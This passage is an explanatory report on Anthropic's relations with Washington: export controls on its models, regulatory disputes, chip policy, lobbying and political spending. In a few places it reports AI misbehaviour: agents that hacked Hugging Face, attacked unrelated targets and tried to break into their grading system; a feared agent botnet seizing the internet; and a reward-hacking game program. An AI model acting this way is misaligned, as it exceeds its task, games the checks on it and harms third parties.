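- It will give selected agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, and assign its own staff to help.
- It will promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for the government's tests.
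- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of this extends work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The commitments are less voluntary than they look, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Lutnick also wrote that the company had agreed to work on protocols for future models. Cuéllar, who now leads Anthropic's relations with governments, became responsible for these commitments when he started in August.

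Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. A scale would not have settled whether Anthropic or the NSA was right about that, but officials would have had to say which score they were acting on.

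### Criticism and defence

Many critics objected most to the procedure. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* noted that the White House had chosen a voluntary review system only ten days earlier, then bypassed it to use the "least answerable instrument it had". CEPA, a think tank, complained that the government had cleared the model and then disabled it with a legal tool meant for foreign adversaries. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now switch off an AI company's product each time someone found a flaw.

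Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. It also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control.

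Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter does not need one. He denied that the directive was a reaction to Jassy's call and said the government had made its own assessment of how dangerous it would be to let the model spread. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

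His answer is partly plausible. The government had examined Fable before its release and had worried about Mythos for weeks, so it was not starting from nothing on 11 June. But he did not say what the evaluation had found, and CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards makes his answer harder to accept.

A more general defence of acting fast is that a month of public comment would be useless if a jailbreak gave attackers a serious weapon. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allowed that the directive might reflect a legitimate security concern, or might be a disproportionate response to one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models two days before the directive, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted a statutory process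 that protected against arbitrary decisions, and the company said the directive did not meet that standard.

William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, was less hopeful than either side. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption, while loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia. He also doubted that any technical fix would last.

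### Has Commerce used the power again?

No second directive against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. One could still have been issued, because these letters, unlike ordinary regulations, are private unless someone discloses them.

The government may not need to send many. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward. In June, a person familiar with the events had similarly described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

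Kessler also said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But the next major export rule, which took effect on 19 November, controls remote access to advanced chips and servers, not to models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same rule formally deleted the Biden-era entry for model weights from the list of controlled technologies. Unless Commerce writes a new rule for models, it would probably have to control the next model by private letter again.

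## Disputes over AI regulation and chip sales to China

The Pentagon's label and the June directive came after months of argument between Anthropic and the Trump administration over whether states should regulate AI developers and whether American firms should sell advanced chips to China. Both disputes continued after Fable went back on sale, and in September 2026 Amodei started another by calling for the whole industry to slow down.

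### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's charge

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, set off the first public clash with a talk he published on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark thought people who turned on the light in 2025 would find real creatures, which were "powerful and somewhat unpredictable" AI systems.

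Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid". One reason for his fear dated from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish line, because circling scored more points. Clark thinks language models have the same underlying problem, since their training also rewards a rough stand-in for what people want. He also worried that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

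His requests were mild. He wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety, and AI systems that misbehave. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that people like him should have policy ideas ready. A reader who already distrusted Anthropic could interpret this as a plan to use a crisis to push for more ambitious policies.

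David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House AI adviser, responded on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that the frustration had been building for months.

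Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably did little to win over the White House.

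### Who gains when compliance is costly?

Regulatory capture means that a company or industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. Sacks's charge depends on the fact that much of the cost of following a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $7 billion in revenue would spend 0.07% of its revenue, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. If the startup gives up, the large company can gain its customers and may end up better off than without the rule.

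Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

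This is a good answer to the simplest version of the charge, because the startup in the example would have none of the law's heavier duties. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller developer with a big enough model still has to report serious incidents. Large developers could pass their costs on to the startups that buy from them, but they were already publishing most of what the law requires.

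Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state AI legislation. Senator Wiener introduced California's first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024, and Amodei had mixed feelings about it. Anthropic did encourage state legislation afterward. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, that the company had supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

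The capture argument has more force against what Amodei proposed in that essay. He thought the risks were now clear enough to go beyond transparency, and took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of the AI
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

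The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or have it withdrawn.

None of the elements he listed exempts companies with low revenue. A startup that had raised $1 billion to train its first model might have to wait for approval before it earned anything, while Anthropic already has staff who do this kind of testing. The power to withdraw a model would also be hardest on developers that let anyone download their models, including some of Anthropic's competitors, because they cannot take back copies that people already have.

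But few companies can afford to train such a model, and the government could use the power against Anthropic. Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days later, with no such protection in place, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market.

Clark and Amodei were writing about the boat five years before Anthropic existed, which suggests they did not invent their fears to sell regulation. But they could be sincere and still find it easier to see the merits of rules that would benefit Anthropic.

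Amodei thanked Cuéllar and his fellow trustees Richard Fontaine and Neil Buddy Shah for comments on a draft of the June essay, which suggests that Cuéllar knew these proposals before he took the job. Amodei did not say whether Cuéllar agreed with them. The acknowledgment also shows that the trustees advised on public policy while they were supposed to be overseeing the company.

In his October statement, Amodei also responded to the complaint that Claude leaned left. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other companies' models. In a Stanford study that May, users had rated many rival models as more biased than Claude. Amodei conceded that no model is perfectly balanced. These studies are decent evidence about the models of early 2025, but the president's post about the company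 four months after Amodei's statement showed that they had not changed his mind.

### State laws and federal preemption

Both sides said they wanted a national policy on AI. They disagreed about what should happen to state laws until there was one.

In 2025 Republicans tried to settle this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package, at first included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped the states from acting "without offering a federal alternative". He said a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws and that he had proposed one months earlier, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

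The argument for clearing away state laws first is that a small company cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules, and that Congress may take years to write its own, by which time the state laws would be harder to replace. The best argument for Anthropic's preferred order, with federal rules first, is that state laws give AI companies a reason to accept a federal law, if only to make the rules uniform. Once Congress has barred the states from acting, a company that dislikes regulation can simply oppose every federal bill.

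By November 2025 Republicans were again seeking support for a measure to block states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That effort did not produce a law either. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but only under powers Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Amodei's objection to the moratorium also applies to the order, since striking down a state's safety rules in court does not replace them with federal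 ones.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that was closer to what Anthropic had asked for. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write some existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

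The bill would pre-empt only state laws on AI development, a scope that GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also described. SB 53 would presumably be suspended, because it regulates how companies develop frontier models. A state law on how employers use AI to choose among job applicants might well survive.

The draft addressed Amodei's complaint about the moratorium by offering in exchange federal audits, which SB 53 does not require. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei published his own proposal six days later and took no position on the draft.

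Congress had passed neither preemption nor a federal standard by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in force. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that Democratic control will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A plain ten-year moratorium now looks very unlikely, but an exchange like the one in the June draft is at least possible.

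### Advanced chips for China

Anthropic wanted the federal government to restrict chip sales to China more tightly. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for customers. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei responded to the argument that state regulation would help China win. He said the real danger was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", and named Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies on this issue.

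The administration nevertheless decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, export some advanced chips to China. In January 2026 Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson later asked Clark why private companies should be allowed to build AI at all if it is like a nuclear weapon. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that the problem is how to govern the factory. His answer describes the problem fairly, but it weakens Amodei's comparison, because most of what the factory makes is harmless.

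Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the argument more fully. If AI becomes a "country of geniuses in a data center", a government could assign 10 million geniuses each to military strategy, weapons design and intelligence. On this view, chips determine both how many geniuses a country has and how clever they are. China could copy the best American model and still be weaker if it had only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies.

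The opposing view, as Amodei describes it, treats AI as a matter of trade, in which America wins by spreading its technology worldwide. Chinese developers who build on American chips depend on an American supplier and help pay for its research. If Washington cuts them off, they have to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese chipmakers gain a large home market that no foreign rival can enter. William Reinsch's warning about the Fable controls, that strict limits push buyers toward other suppliers, also applies to chip sales.

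Limits on chip sales could both slow Chinese AI developers for the next few years and speed up Chinese chipmaking over the next ten. Which effect matters more depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. Amodei thinks it could take only another year or two at the current rate of progress, so he cares most about the near term. Someone who expects it to take 20 years should worry more about creating a strong competitor to Nvidia.

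Amodei also wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, to make it harder for China to build its own chips. He called two bills pending in June, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Such restrictions would answer part of the objection, but only if the allied countries that make the machines agree to give up the sales.

He credits the existing controls with a major part of America's lead in AI. The lead is not large on every task, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the flaws behind the June directive. But that was one narrow task, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy any chip.

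Anthropic's own interest is easier to see here than with SB 53, because fewer chips for China means weaker Chinese competitors and perhaps more chips for American buyers like Anthropic. Amodei could reply that the company has also given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. In October 2025 he said no other frontier developer had done the same.

The administration has since tightened part of the rules with a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November. It closes a gap in the older controls on chip shipments, under which a company that could not import a chip might still rent time on one in another country. Amodei still wanted more, and that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he listed "holding the line on export controls" as part of his plan for dealing with China.

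### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei went further than he had in June. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how quickly they make AI more capable so that safety work can keep up, though he did not propose that they stop training models. The first of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors.

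The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to break into the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal estimate, and the problem could be real even if his timeline is wrong.

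He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively, so looking for danger in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent it could be verified.

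Amodei had already explained why the last step is the hardest. "I don't trust China at all," he told ABC News in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), adding that China would have used a model like Mythos to attack the United States. This distrust explains why he supports both a slowdown and chip limits. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible beforehand.

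OpenAI was also calling for a slowdown, which *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described as a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told both companies to go ahead and slow down. He reasoned that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he objected to what they wanted in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products.

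The cartel worry is reasonable. When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Sacks's advice puts the companies in a difficult position, because antitrust law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult. Without a waiver, a company can slow down without antitrust risk only if it acts alone, and then it loses customers to the others.

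Product liability has the advantage that no official has to decide in advance which models are safe. It works best when harm is frequent, victims can tell who caused it, and the company can pay. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a rare event, and victims might not be able to tell who caused it, nor the company be able to pay.

Sacks told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had drawn new attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump had also mostly dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*).

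The White House's actions later that month were friendlier than these remarks. Amodei said its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, supported steps similar to the embedded evaluators. He also applauded the administration's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In November he called for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting how far AI could improve itself. The administration had accepted part of his first step as a voluntary measure, but he wanted it to be compulsory.

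### Energy and other common ground

The two sides agreed most clearly on energy. Amodei supported Trump's efforts to expand the country's power supply for AI, and joined him at a summit on the subject in Pennsylvania. Amodei pointed out in October 2025 that Anthropic had also publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, joined a White House pledge on AI in health care, and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1.

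Anthropic supports expanding the supply of electricity and computing power, both of which it needs in enormous amounts. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover the increase when data centers push up local electricity prices, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. He thinks public hostility to data centers largely expresses wider fears about jobs and the economy, which cheaper electricity would not resolve.

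Amodei is also closer to the administration's general dislike of regulation on products that AI helps develop. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to deliver many more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants the Food and Drug Administration to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments, and to approve drugs faster when they clearly work.

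## How Anthropic deals with Washington

Anthropic deals with Washington through its own staff, outside advisers, lobbyists, election donations and direct agreements with the administration. Its spending on lobbying and elections rose sharply in 2026, the year the government blacklisted it and forced its best models off the market. The company had already made its largest known political donations when Cuéllar took charge in August.

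### The policy team

Jack Clark, the co-founder whose essay David Sacks had attacked, was still head of policy in mid-February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. He later moved to the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. Sarah Heck, who had gone with Dario Amodei to meet Hegseth in February, took over the policy team.

Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei and oversees both policy and government relations, so Heck presumably reports to him. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reported that the company's former general counsel now coordinates with foreign governments, but it is unclear whether that role is part of Cuéllar's team.

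Until August Anthropic had no chief global affairs officer, and in a crisis Dario Amodei usually went to Washington himself. This takes up a lot of a chief executive's time and tends to make any disagreement with the company personal. Cuéllar gives officials another senior person to call. But on 12 June they wanted Amodei to promise to withdraw Fable, and Cuéllar may not have the authority to make such a promise.

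OpenAI and Meta filled their equivalent posts earlier, with people who had spent years doing political work for companies. OpenAI gave the job in 2024 to Chris Lehane, a veteran of Bill Clinton's White House who had worked for Airbnb. Meta promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican and former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, in January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. Anthropic chose Cuéllar, a Democrat with little experience of corporate politics, a year and a half into Trump's term.

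### The advisory council and Chris Liddell

Anthropic had been recruiting former officials well before the Pentagon dispute. On 27 August 2025 it announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council that included a former US senator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reported that the council would guide the use of Claude in defense and government, and described it as a way for the company to secure its position in a lucrative market. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council.

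Advisers like these have no authority over the company or the government. They can explain how a department makes decisions, and officials they used to work with may return their calls. That is useful for winning a contract, but it probably helped Anthropic much less six months later, when the defense secretary set the company a deadline. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic consulted the council then or whether any member spoke to the Pentagon, but the company was still designated a supply-chain risk.

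Liddell's appointment to the board, announced on 13 February 2026, also did not prevent Trump from ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude two weeks later. Liddell was deputy chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term and helped oversee initiatives on technology, the economy and regulation. He had earlier been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Daniela Amodei praised his record of helping organizations "when the stakes are highest".

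That alone does not make Liddell's appointment a failure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose him to supervise the company's managers, and a director who spent his time lobbying his old colleagues would be neglecting that job. He also brings the board knowledge of how a Trump White House makes decisions, which may have helped when relations improved in the summer. But service in the first Trump administration does not guarantee influence in the second, and nobody involved has said publicly that his experience helped.

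### Lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They do not have to disclose what they asked for, so Anthropic's filings are useful for learning which issues concern the company but reveal little about its requests.

Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, less than OpenAI. In the next quarter it spent $910,000 and OpenAI spent $620,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). A year later Anthropic was still spending more than OpenAI, but much less than the largest technology companies.

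| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | $6.5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.5 million in these six months, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, but at its average revenue for the period, it took in that $3.5 million in less than an hour.

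Anthropic's lobbying closely follows its troubles. In the spring of 2025 it lobbied on export controls, competition with China, and the AI provisions of Trump's tax and spending package, which then included the moratorium on state AI laws. In early 2026 its lobbyists talked to lawmakers about Pentagon procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the main issues in the fight with Hegseth. In the quarter of the Fable shutdown they concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

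Anthropic has hired lobbying firms from both parties, the Washington Examiner reported. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Anthropic and five other technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. The count includes 30 outside lobbyists who represent two or more of the six companies. Sharing a lobbyist makes sense when rivals want the same thing, such as more electricity, but it could be awkward when they disagree about regulation.

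It is difficult to say what Anthropic has gained from its lobbying. The best result on a subject it lobbied on was probably the Senate's 99-to-1 vote to remove the moratorium, but a majority that large had many causes besides one company's $910,000. Relief from the supply-chain-risk designation came from a judge in San Francisco rather than Congress, and it was only part of what Anthropic wanted. Commerce lifted the June controls after talks with the company's technical staff and a change to Fable's safeguards. Lobbyists may have helped arrange the talks, but building the classifier was technical work.

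Nvidia's experience also suggests that spending is a poor measure of influence. Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, well below Anthropic's total, Stan reported. It lobbied on export control rules earlier in the year, Axios noted, and the administration has let it sell some advanced chips to China over Amodei's strong objections. Nvidia may have better access to the president, or officials may have found its argument more convincing.

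Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a government watchdog group, put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. POGO seems to use a different method from the one behind the figures above, since its percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while those figures add up to $4.4 million for the three companies. The rise is therefore more informative than the total, and neither shows how much Anthropic spent.

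Meta still spent the most on lobbying of the large technology companies that quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The antitrust talk in the headline probably concerns plans like Amodei's for a coordinated slowdown.

### Election money

A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office. Anthropic has a political action committee that can donate to candidates, but it can only use money that employees choose to contribute, and it can give each candidate at most $5,000 per election. A candidate who runs in both a primary and a general election could receive at most $10,000 from it.

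A company can give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Some nonprofit groups can also spend on elections, often without naming their donors.

Anthropic's large gifts went to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI. The company gave it $40 million in two donations, including $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) in the New York Post. The total is more than 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors safeguards on AI, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

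Some of the money went into a Democratic primary in New York. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Earle described this as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, and he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

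The defeat was expensive, but it is weak evidence about whether voters want AI regulated. Both men were Democrats from the same legislature, and a primary depends on many things besides AI. Other politicians may still have learned something from it, since the sponsor of a major AI law faced a well-funded opposition campaign and lost. With its money, Anthropic could at best reassure the next sponsor that somebody would pay for a defense.

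By September, Public First Action had spent little of its money, according to Earle. One of its few purchases was a roughly $100,000 ad praising Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had called government oversight of AI "essential".

The November midterms went better for supporters of AI regulation. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Anthropic's donations therefore probably had little to do with the Democrats' victory in both houses, which will give the company a friendlier Congress in January.

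Critics object to the spending whichever side it supports. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-tied political groups before the midterms. The center compared this with the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign against strict regulation. It argued that such sums drown out the many other people AI will affect, and called for an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

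Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception, but it doesn't address Campaign Legal Center's complaint that a company should not help choose the people who write its rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat now at the think tank CEPA, made the same charge as Sacks, telling Earle that regulation benefits a company when "it hinders your competitors".

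Anthropic's best defense of its political spending is that its rivals were already spending. If only opponents of regulation pay for campaigns, a legislator who supports it takes a risk without any backing. That justifies Anthropic's spending under the present rules, though any donor on any side could make the same argument.

The donations may also have made Cuéllar's job harder. Republicans who see Anthropic as a Democratic company can point to Reed Hastings, one of its directors, who with his wife gave more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. These gifts were personal, but an already suspicious White House official may not care.

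### Briefings for the 2028 candidates

In early October Anthropic advertised for a political programs lead to build a team that would work with presidential candidates from both parties. According to the job description, which Forlini quoted, this person will identify the likely candidates, offer them and their advisers "AI policy education" on equal terms, and prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to them. The work will continue through the writing of the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration.

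Starting early could help Anthropic, because a candidate has more time to learn about AI in 2027 than a president will have in 2029, and advisers who draft a campaign's AI policy often go on to work in the government. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, told Forlini that the company was beginning to build relationships with "whomever will be in the White House in 2029". The approach also reduces the risk of depending on one party. When Trump returned to office, Anthropic had many friends among Biden's former officials, but they could do little to help it.

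Bruce Freed, president of the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, had not seen such a formal program before. Companies usually deal with campaigns through their government affairs staff. He thought Anthropic's purpose was "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Shaping regulation seems more likely, since Amodei has asked for compulsory testing and for the government to have the power to block models.

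A more specific problem is that the person in this job will also run the company's political funding program. Anthropic may sincerely offer every campaign the same briefing, but a candidate who knows that the briefer also handles donations has a reason to agree with what she hears. Separating the two roles would take little effort and make the promise of equal treatment more believable.

The program had no results to show by early December 2026, with the first primaries more than a year away.

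### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Dario Amodei and several other technology executives went to the White House on 29 September and signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and Trump signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term.

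The White House announced dates on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to meet them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its own rules.

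Anthropic already has plenty of people working on safety, so it should easily meet the first half of what is due in December. The auditor matters more, because California's legislature had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 and the accord brings back a voluntary version for six of the most important companies. It could also help Anthropic commercially, since a careful developer loses less business to rivals that have to spend time and money on the same precautions.

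How much the audits achieve will depend on who sees the results. Suppose Anthropic's auditor finds that the company released a model without finishing a test that its published safety framework requires. The accord is voluntary, so Anthropic would not face a fine under it. But SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million if he learned of the finding. If the report went only to the company's managers, they could quietly fix the problem or ignore it.

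The commitments Anthropic made in June to get Fable back are narrower than the accord but have more force behind them, because breaking them could bring back the export controls. A company that abandons the accord mainly risks its reputation and the president's goodwill. After the year it had, Anthropic probably takes the risk of losing that goodwill seriously.

The accord also helped Anthropic as a sign of better relations. Seven months after Trump had denounced the company, its chief executive joined him at the White House with the rest of the industry. But relations with the Pentagon did not improve. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Section 4713 designation four days earlier, and signing the accord did not remove it.

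### The Genesis pledge

Anthropic has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific and technological discovery with AI. That averages $50 million a year, about seven times the company's annual lobbying spending at its early 2026 rate. The pledge may cost Anthropic less if part of it is access to Claude, because running the model costs the company less than it charges customers.

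Anthropic's spending on better tools for scientists is the easiest of its Washington expenses to defend on its merits. The tools might help a scientist find a new material or a drug, while a campaign ad benefits a politician. The spending also fits Amodei's belief that AI will do the most good in science, and it supports a project the administration cares about.

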